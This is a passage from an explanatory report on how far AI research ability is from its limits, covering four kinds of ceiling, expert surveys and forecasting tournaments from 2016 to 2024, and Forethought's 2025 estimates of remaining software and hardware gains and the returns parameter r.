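# How far AI research ability is from its ceiling, and how forecasters have judged the room left

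## What a ceiling on AI research ability could mean

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes gathering data, inventing and testing algorithms and training methods, and designing the chips and software they run on. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now give a growing share of it to their own AI systems, so one generation of models helps build the next. The speed of AI progress over the next few years depends heavily on how much better these systems can still get at research, which nobody knows.

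If AI research ability has little room left to improve, handing research over to AI would bring a burst of quick progress, after which the pace would drop back. If a great deal of room remains, each improved system would also be a better researcher and find the next improvement sooner, so the pace could keep rising for a long time. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) call the short burst a "fizzle" and the long climb an "explosion" in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both begin with AI taking over more and more of the work. Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence can settle which is under way, because progress would look the same with a ceiling that nobody has reached yet as with no ceiling.

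A *ceiling* here means the best achievable performance, and *headroom* means the distance from present performance to that ceiling. Headroom varies widely between tasks. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace, gives tic-tac-toe as a clear example of a task with none, because a machine cannot win more often than the best human players do. Weather forecasting may also lack headroom, because chaos limits prediction however clever the forecaster. Grace expects far more headroom in tasks that people do with clumsy methods, such as arithmetic before calculators, and in tasks where only thinking time limits speed. Grace guessed that the tasks that will matter most have a lot of headroom, but left the question open.

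### Four ceilings

Calling a system "close to the ceiling" means little without specifying which ceiling. Discussions of AI research refer to four, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The most familiar is the **human ceiling**, the performance of the best human researchers. Experimenters can measure the distance to it by giving people and AI systems the same research problems and computing budget, then comparing their results over hours, weeks and months. A stricter test would be to remove all the human researchers from a company and see whether progress slows. Grace points out that "human level" changes as people get better tools. An AI system that makes pictures is much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who has AI tools. The comparison is also complicated because research is mostly collective. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand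 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A system slightly better than the best single researcher might therefore add little by itself but a great deal as a hundred thousand copies. AI systems could also pass this ceiling, and Toner and colleagues list how far performance could rise above expert level as an open question.

The **test ceiling** is the top score of a particular test. The distance to it is the maximum minus the score, which is easy to calculate but much harder to interpret. When systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them (researchers call this saturation), they may still have room to improve at the work the test samples. Tests of AI research sample that work unevenly. Toner and colleagues arrange it as a ladder of four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy for a whole programme of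 research. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs, so even a perfect score on engineering would leave those unmeasured.

Research also needs chips, because researchers test an idea for a better training method by training a model with it, and a company can run only so many trials at once. The **compute ceiling** is the fastest progress that a given stock of computing power allows, regardless of how many researchers share it or how able they are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines it as the speed that software progress approaches as the amount of thinking grows without limit and the chips stay fixed. If a laboratory doubles its researchers, human or artificial, without adding computing power, and its discoveries barely increase, it is near this ceiling.

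The last limit is the **software ceiling**. Any level of ability must require some minimum amount of computation, which no algorithm can reduce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On one simple measure, matching how well OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 predicted text, efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This gain does not show how much improvement remains. To estimate that, one would want a theoretical minimum, a comparison with a more efficient learner (usually the human brain), or signs that discoveries are growing scarce. The limit is clear for some components, such as a kernel, the low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip, which can at most double in speed if it already runs at 50% efficiency.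 The limit for software as a whole is guesswork, and numerical estimates from 2025 differ widely.

The compute ceiling limits how fast progress can be at any moment, because chips are scarce, while the software ceiling limits how much progress is possible in total. A laboratory could have enough chips to progress very quickly but little room left to improve its software, or plenty of room but too few chips to progress quickly.

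Present performance, the lower end of the measurement, also depends on how a model is run. A model with good tools and several days of running time does more than the same model answering once with its default settings. Toner and colleagues describe how, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed poor tooling and predicted that models would catch up quickly once the tools improved.

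Extra running time also helps, up to a point. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the returns from spending money on AI agents and on people in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents do better than people on small budgets but fall behind as budgets grow and the work gets harder. More money alone therefore closes only part of the distance to the human ceiling, at least for the agents in that comparison.

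### The parts of AI research

AI research is a cycle. A researcher might suspect that a different mixture of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher picks an experiment that is cheap enough to run and likely to be informative, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips while watching for crashes, and works out whether the difference in the results is real. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they spent their time. Forming hypotheses seemed to take little of it, while coding and debugging took far more, even for senior people. The researchers regarded both forming hypotheses and writing and debugging code as vital.

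*Research taste* is the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Making these choices takes few hours, but it matters a great deal because many ideas fail and a large experiment ties up expensive chips whether or not researchers learn anything from it.

AI systems have advanced further in some parts of the research cycle than in others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company wrote code themselves in 2021–2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 had agents that wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. Judgement has lagged behind. In April 2026 Anthropic said the speed-up from its Mythos Preview model was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by Thomas Kwa of METR, 2026). The two overlap, however. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an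 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Choosing between two written proposals takes some taste, though it is a much narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should work on next year.

Part of the reason for the unevenness is that some improvements are harder to check than others. An agent can find out in minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, then try again. A new model architecture may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with improvements that are easy to verify. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. They start from the common observation that agents now contribute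 to frontier research without human help, but take only the low-hanging fruit.

A system can therefore be near the ceiling at writing code but far from it at choosing experiments, and the weaker skill may limit its overall research output. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code is useless without a matching amount of thought. Writing code instantly would then free half the day for thinking and at most double the researcher's output. Toner and colleagues call this pattern Amdahl's law, after a rule about the speed of computers.

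Kwa argues that real research is not so rigid. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and under the strict version code output could not have risen more than twofold. Kwa concedes that AI may write longer code for the same result, or code that hardly anybody needs. But this would have to inflate the figure at least fourfold to fit the strict version, which is a lot. It seems more likely that extra code can replace some of the other work, for instance when a researcher tries five variants instead of debating at length which is best.

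The software being improved has the same structure. If two processes each use half of the computation in a training run, and AI cuts the computation needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt": progress is fast on the component that AI is good at improving, then stalls on the other. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers reviewed the reasons an acceleration might not last and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

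### Measuring the pace

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs a third of the computation has six times the effective compute. Forecasters usually count such gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a millionfold gain is six orders of magnitude. The measure is useful because it puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. However, the same increase does not necessarily improve ability equally everywhere, and a method may help large models more than small ones.

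Two other quantities sound alike but can differ widely. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to match what they do with AI. *Acceleration of progress* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in some earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns acceleration. It put the pace of capability gains at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) Doubling the pace of progress normally takes much more than doubling labour, because labour is only one input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that progress needs both researchers to come up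 with ideas worth testing and chips to find out which of them work.

Economists describe such a relationship with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest one for AI research is

progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Here *progress* is the speed at which software improves. *Labour* is the amount of research work, by people or machines, and *compute* is experiment compute, the chips that test ideas, as opposed to those that train or serve finished models. An exponent of 0.5 is a square root. Set both inputs to 1 today, so that progress is also 1. Now let AI multiply labour by ten while the chips stay the same:

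10^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 3.2

Ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the software progress, so a year's worth of improvement takes a little under four months. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress. Doubling the pace through labour alone requires four times as much labour.

The exponents are guesses. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and with those numbers Kwa calculates that progress doubles at a labour uplift of about 3.5. A larger simplification is that the formula, a type known as Cobb-Douglas, allows enough labour to produce any speed, whereas in other production functions fixed compute caps the speed-up. Research taste is also hard to fit into the formula, because a system that picks better experiments learns more from each chip, which is more like having extra chips than extra staff.

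The formula also doesn't determine how long the higher speed lasts. Cunningham and colleagues note that in many industries, steady progress has needed more and more research effort because the easier discoveries come first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a similar effect in its model, where returns to research worsen as software approaches its limits.

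### One system against all four

Suppose that on month-long projects, expert judges rate the work of a hypothetical AI system, Heron, as equal to that of the best researchers at the company that built it. Heron scores 98 out of 100 on the standard test of research engineering. It makes the company's software improve five times as fast as before, and on the company's present chips, no amount of extra labour could raise that to more than six times. The best possible algorithms would produce an equally capable system with a ten-thousandth of the computation the company used.

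Heron is at or near the ceiling when compared with people, the test or the chips, but it is four orders of magnitude below the limits of software. Each comparison matters for a different decision. A harder test would reopen the gap in scores even if Heron stayed the same, and more chips would raise the compute ceiling.

The software ceiling determines how long the fast period lasts. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year, which is one published estimate for the main stage of training. At five times that pace, it would grow by a factor of 3^5, or 243, each year. Heron would then cover the four orders of magnitude in about twenty months if the pace held, though it would probably slow as the easy discoveries ran out. If only a factor of ten were left to find, Heron would reach the ceiling in about five months at the same pace.

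## 2016 to 2024: surveys ask when research will be automated, not how far it can go

Early pollsters of AI experts mostly asked for dates and rarely asked how much room a system like Heron would have left to improve. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also asked what would come next, and the experts expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, less than thirty years later. For the next decade, pollsters continued to ask careful questions about timing and only a few brief ones about what would follow.

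### Three surveys of published researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with authors from the same conferences. In October 2023 it widened the sample to six publication venues and offered each respondent $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports both later rounds. The questions hardly changed, so the three surveys are comparable.

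Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern what is feasible, regardless of adoption.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
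| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| All tasks: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three points, for instance a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 70. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. A date such as 2047 is therefore the middle of a very wide spread, and few respondents may have chosen it as their own estimate.

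The occupation questions included one about the respondents' own job. In 2016, people who had taken their first degree in Europe gave a median of 80 years until machines could replace AI researchers. The median was 109 years for those from Asia and about 124 for those from North America, which puts the date between 2096 and 2140. The same three groups gave medians of 31 to 46 years for surgeons. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier (the margin of error runs from 9 to 35), at least among respondents who had to name a year. The date for surgeons moved by only 6 years, and the date for truck drivers did not move. Even so, Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 still expected AI researchers to be replaced after surgeons, and later than 2050. When respondents wrote in the occupation they thought would be automated last, they named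 jobs in computing and mathematics more often than any other kind. Researchers may know better than outsiders how hard their work is, or they may overestimate its difficulty.

These answers are hard to reconcile, because if machines can do every task better than people by 2047, they can do AI research by then. The answers about specific tasks sharpen the conflict. In the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents expected AI to replicate a good machine-learning study within 12 years. They expected it to carry out a new study and write a paper fit for a leading conference within 19 years, or by 2042, with no human help after the first instruction. Perhaps they thought that a researcher's job involves much more than producing papers. The wording of the questions probably also affected their answers.

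AI has progressed faster than several of the task forecasts predicted. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. The survey required a solution without human help, and OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 come close to meeting that condition. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a model that received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Respondents also expected AI to build a payment website from scratch, and to download and fine-tune a language model, by 2028. The coding agents of 2026 seem easily able to do both, since they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2042 forecast for a machine-learning paper also seems likely to prove too late.

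A fair objection to all three surveys is that the wrong people answered. In 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, even though companies train the largest models. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. But AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting enthusiasts, and the 7.6% figure suggests that this worked.

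### How the wording moved the dates

The table shows the largest framing effect. The dates for AI doing every task and doing every occupation lay 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, though the two achievements sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about specific jobs, ending with the one the respondent thought would be automated last, and picturing that hardest case first probably led people to put "all occupations" further off. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite the instructions.

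The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent forecaster's answers would imply the same probabilities either way. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace (2022) notes that this effect looked very robust in 2016 and appeared again in 2022. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the researchers average the two.

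That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year fall in the combined date between 2022 and 2023, the result that drew most attention. The fall was still real, because both years used the same mixture of forms, and even the half with the later date in 2023 was below the combined 37 years from 2022. The change between surveys is therefore much more reliable than any single date.

A third estimate came from asking respondents how much of the gap to human performance had closed in the area of AI they had worked in longest, since they began working in it. AI Impacts projected the same rate forward and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. This is the closest the surveys came to measuring the distance to human-level performance, but it doesn't cover how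 far AI could go beyond that level, and a median across separate areas doesn't show when one system could do everything.

### The questions closest to headroom

Three questions in each survey were about what would happen after human-level AI. In one, respondents judged how likely an argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. The percentages for 2016 come from Grace and colleagues, those for 2022 from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and those for 2023 from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

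| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The median answer was "about even" in every survey, but fewer than a quarter of respondents chose it in any of them, so reporting only the median could suggest a consensus that didn't exist. Among the rest, somewhat more doubted the argument than found it likely. After 2016, a slightly smaller share chose the top of the scale, and the distribution otherwise barely changed.

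Respondents also estimated the chance that, once human-level AI exists, global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten". In all three surveys, the median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The last question was about the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median for two years was 10% in all three surveys, and the median for thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys.

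Respondents typically rated a tenfold acceleration of technology as more likely than machines that far outclass people. These views are consistent, since a large number of systems near the top of human ability could produce that acceleration. But it would be rash to assume many respondents reasoned this way, because different people answered the two questions and most had thought little about either.

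None of the three questions measures headroom cleanly. The tenfold speed-up concerns technology in general, so someone who expects rapid AI progress could still give a low answer because drug trials and factory construction are slow. It also measures only speed, and progress could be fast for a short time before discoveries run out. The question about vastly better machines comes closer, but it defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a respondent who expected AI to match the best humans at a thousandth of the cost, but never surpass them, should have answered yes.

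One more set of answers bears on the compute ceiling. In 2022 respondents imagined that only half as many researchers had worked on AI over the past decade, and the median estimate was that progress would have been 25% lower. In the production function of the previous section, with everything else fixed, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.42:

0.5^0.42 ≈ 0.75

Ten times the labour would then give 10^0.42, or about 2.6 times the progress, a bit less than the 3.2 from an exponent of 0.5. Respondents thought cheaper computing mattered more, estimating that progress would have been 60% lower if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. These figures are rough. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023, many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misread them. The labour question also asked about halving the number of human researchers,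 which is a weak guide to what would happen if machines multiplied research labour by ten.

### A tournament's answers in Epoch's model

Forecasters outside the field also took up a narrow question about software. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions and argued over them in teams for four months. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts but are usually not AI specialists, and some of the experts were not either. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

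The following May, the research group Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model, which estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive. The model uses scaling laws, the regular relationship between training computation and performance, to estimate how much effective compute such a system might need. It then projects how much will be available each year, given growth in spending, better chips and more efficient algorithms. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced some of Epoch's numbers in the model with the tournament's answers.

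The input that matters for headroom is algorithmic progress. Tournament forecasters had predicted how much more efficiently people would be able to train an image classifier in 2024 and 2030, compared with AlexNet, a well-known neural network of 2012. By May 2019 efficiency had already improved 44 times. Hadshar converted the forecasts into orders of magnitude per year:

| Input or output | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
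|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Largest training run ($ millions) | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Because yearly rates compound, the superforecasters' range amounts to an improvement of 8 to 100 times over ten years, and Epoch's to about 130 to 3 million times. In a second table, Hadshar gives Epoch's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35–0.75, which would widen the gap. Growth in spending affected the final date slightly more than algorithmic progress did.

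A few of the forecasters' reasons are arguments about a ceiling. One team thought there must be hard limits on how little computation could produce a strong image classifier. Others expected improvement to stop once models were good enough, or doubted that anybody would keep working on efficiency now that very large models were in fashion. Several pointed out that such rapid growth usually falls back towards the average. Some teams simply extended the trend, so that a 44-fold gain in seven years becomes a further gain of 44^(10/7), or about 220-fold, over the ten years to 2030.

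The cautious forecasts have done badly so far. On the GPT-2 measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. That is twice the superforecasters' upper figure and well inside Epoch's range. The measure covers text, so it doesn't settle the tournament question, which was about images. The superforecasters missed more clearly on spending. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million.

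When the organisers asked superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%, whereas the model had produced 53% from their own inputs. For the experts, the two figures were 16% and 65%.

Part of the explanation is that superforecasters supplied only some of the inputs. Epoch supplied the estimate of how much computation is enough, and most of the model's structure. Someone who believes that present methods will fail with any amount of computation can forecast its growth quite accurately and still reject the model's result. The direct question also used a different definition of transformative AI, which required a year in which world economic output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. Even very capable systems might take decades to have that effect, or might never have it if regulation, construction or some other bottleneck limits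 growth. If one accepts the model's 53% and assumes that such growth could come only after the AI it forecasts, the superforecasters were giving the growth about a one-in-fourteen chance of following by 2070. That seems very low, so most of them would probably have disputed the 53%.

Their direct answer was not very stable either. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median probability for the same kind of growth by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than the 3.75% they later gave for a period thirty years shorter. The precise figure means little at such small probabilities, but they clearly thought the event very unlikely.

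### Eight interviews in 2024

Owen interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs for Epoch AI about how they expected AI to change their own work over the next five years. Two expected agents that could turn a plain-language description into working code and finished experiments. Based on how these two said they spent their working time, such agents might automate half of it or more. Two others expected modest help, and one of them called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. The remaining four expected something in between, with useful assistants that would fully automate little. Most of the eight stressed that they had low confidence in their predictions.

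All eight expected the speed-up over the next five years to come from engineering, meaning writing and debugging code, but they disagreed about how soon machines would be good enough at it. Owen showed them two sample tasks, a few months before METR released RE-Bench, its test of research engineering. One was to replace a component of a model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. The other was to track down a timing bug in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight thought a system able to do such tasks alone would automate a substantial share of their work hours. One put the share at 60%. Another thought automating the first task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

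They listed reliability, open-ended planning, the use of long documents, depth of reasoning, and novelty as obstacles. One explained why reliability matters more in research than in most software work. If an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake, and has to repeat the experiment to find out. On novelty, another pointed to training methods that work only at very large scale, which an agent can neither copy from earlier work nor discover on a small model. Some also mentioned the number of chips needed to run agents and their experiments.

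Six of the eight interviewees doubted that AI would manage the sample tasks in the near future, which now looks mistaken. Anthropic's coding agents were working on their own from 2025, about four years earlier than the two boldest interviewees had predicted. The 50% upper limit is also hard to defend given Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, even if much of that rise is padding. The prediction that engineering would be automated first has held up well, as has the worry about open-ended judgement.

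### What a date leaves out

Forecasters can name the same year for the automation of AI research and disagree about what happens next. In the 2016 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI at 5% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. Two people, one from each group, could both expect human-level AI in 2061, yet one would think explosive progress by 2063 very unlikely and the other would think it at least as likely as not.

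We also can't tell from the date why they differ. The sceptic may believe that software will by then be close to the best possible, that scarce chips will hold research back however many artificial researchers there are, or that the rest of the economy will respond slowly. Testing each belief requires different evidence, and none of the surveys separated them.

Forecast dates also changed while estimates of headroom did not. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier and the date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier, but every median answer about what happens afterwards stayed the same. Perhaps researchers learned something from ChatGPT and GPT-4 about how fast AI is improving but nothing about how far it can go, which would make these answers reasonable. It is also possible that the median answers of 10%, 20% and 80% are numbers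 people write down when they have no settled view.

Later interviewers did ask what would happen after AI research was automated, and found the same divide among better-informed people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The participants largely agreed on the route from coding assistants to "autonomous AI developers", but their predictions diverged after that.

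## 2025: estimates of how much AI software can still improve

The early surveys did not establish whether people who doubted explosive progress thought AI software would soon reach its limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, puts the remaining improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, a factor of a trillion. Forethought described the note as rough, but reused most of its reasoning that August in a larger model of how fast AI could approach the limit.

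### From a lifetime of learning to the limit

The calculation begins with the human brain, because people seem to learn with far less computation than AI systems do. A lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in which researchers count computation. For the AI side, Forethought chose GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. If the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, training GPT-6 would take about 10^29 FLOP:

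10^29 ÷ 10^24 = 10^5

If an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, people learn with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6 does. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore improve AI software by five orders of magnitude.

Brains are probably not the best possible learners either. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to learn more efficiently than a person does and guess how much each could add.

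| Gain over human learning | Reason to expect it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| More data | A lifetime supplies very little data for so many synapses | 10–100,000× |
| More relevant data | An AI expert spends at most about 8 hours a day learning things that help with AI research | 3–10× |
| Better data | Most lessons are much worse than the best teacher could make them | 3–300× |
| No biological constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse adjusts only to its neighbours | 3–100× |
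| Best human traits combined | People differ widely in ability, so small genetic changes matter a lot | 3–10× |
| Better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best design | 3–30× |
| Better coordination | AI copies could share their internal states instead of talking | 3–10× |

Multiplying the low figures gives 10 × 3^6, or about 7,300, which is just under 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The high figures multiply to 9 × 10^13, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 looked extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the 5 OOMs between GPT-6 and the brain gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

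The largest entry, more data, relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide training compute between a language model's size and the amount of text it reads. The best ratio is about 20 pieces of text for each parameter, or adjustable number. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role to parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data, counting one per second for thirty years. By the Chinchilla ratio, it should have two million times more data. A smaller network with much more data could then perform as well with far less computation. Tamay Besiroglu calculated the reduction at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

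Both parts of that comparison are uncertain. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that nobody knows whether synapses follow laws fitted to language models. A second of seeing and hearing may also contain much more than one piece of data, in which case the brain is less short of data. Still, animals don't live for thousands of years, so it would be surprising if brains had evolved to get the ideal amount of experience.

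Some of the smaller entries also have arguments against them. AI systems can reuse the same parameters in different parts of a network and adjust the whole network at once, which brains can't do. But chips have constraints too, such as slow access to memory, and the brain's hardware and learning method could evolve together, whereas researchers limited to existing chips can't design both together.

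The 12 OOMs describe how much more capable a system could become with a fixed amount of training compute. Forethought does not claim that somebody could reproduce GPT-6 with a trillionth of its computation, which would be 10^17 FLOP, or a few minutes of work for one modern AI chip.

### Better chips and more of them

Forethought's figures for chips are better supported, at least where physics sets the limit. The relevant measure is the number of operations a chip can perform per joule of energy. Epoch AI estimated that present chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient, or roughly 2 OOMs. The physical limit is higher. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase one bit of information, allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumed about ten erasures for each low-precision operation, which puts the ceiling at 3 × 10^19 operations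 per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves roughly 6 OOMs of possible improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably exceed this ceiling.

Companies could also make more chips. AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or about 5 OOMs.

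| What improves | Total gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology | about 18 OOMs |
| Both, plus chip production using energy captured on Earth | about 23 OOMs |
| Both, plus chip production using all the Sun's energy | about 32 OOMs |

Physicists have no equivalent of Landauer's limit for learning, so the software estimate is by far the hardest to defend. It is also the most important for the next few years, because a company can install better software without building a factory.

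### Why progress might speed up or fizzle

How fast software would approach the limit depends on whether AI research labour grows faster than new discoveries become harder to make. Eth and Davidson use a simple example to show how these effects compete in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Suppose one AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

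If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Infinitely many of them would fit into eight months if nothing interfered.

The parameter *r* measures this difference as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last, so a workforce that has doubled finishes it sooner. The pace stays the same if *r* is exactly 1 and falls if *r* is below 1. In the example, *r* is about 0.6 when the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of software, and 1.7 when it rises by half.

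Software could improve dramatically even if progress later fizzled out. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months before progress became much slower. With an *r* of 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

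### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data game-playing and similar systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Image recognition has the best data but is very different from automating AI research, so Davidson and Houlden made five adjustments to the estimate.

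| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces abler AI researchers (×2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and other improvements after the main training run (×1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Chip clusters stop getting larger, so researchers can't find the easy gains at each new size (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

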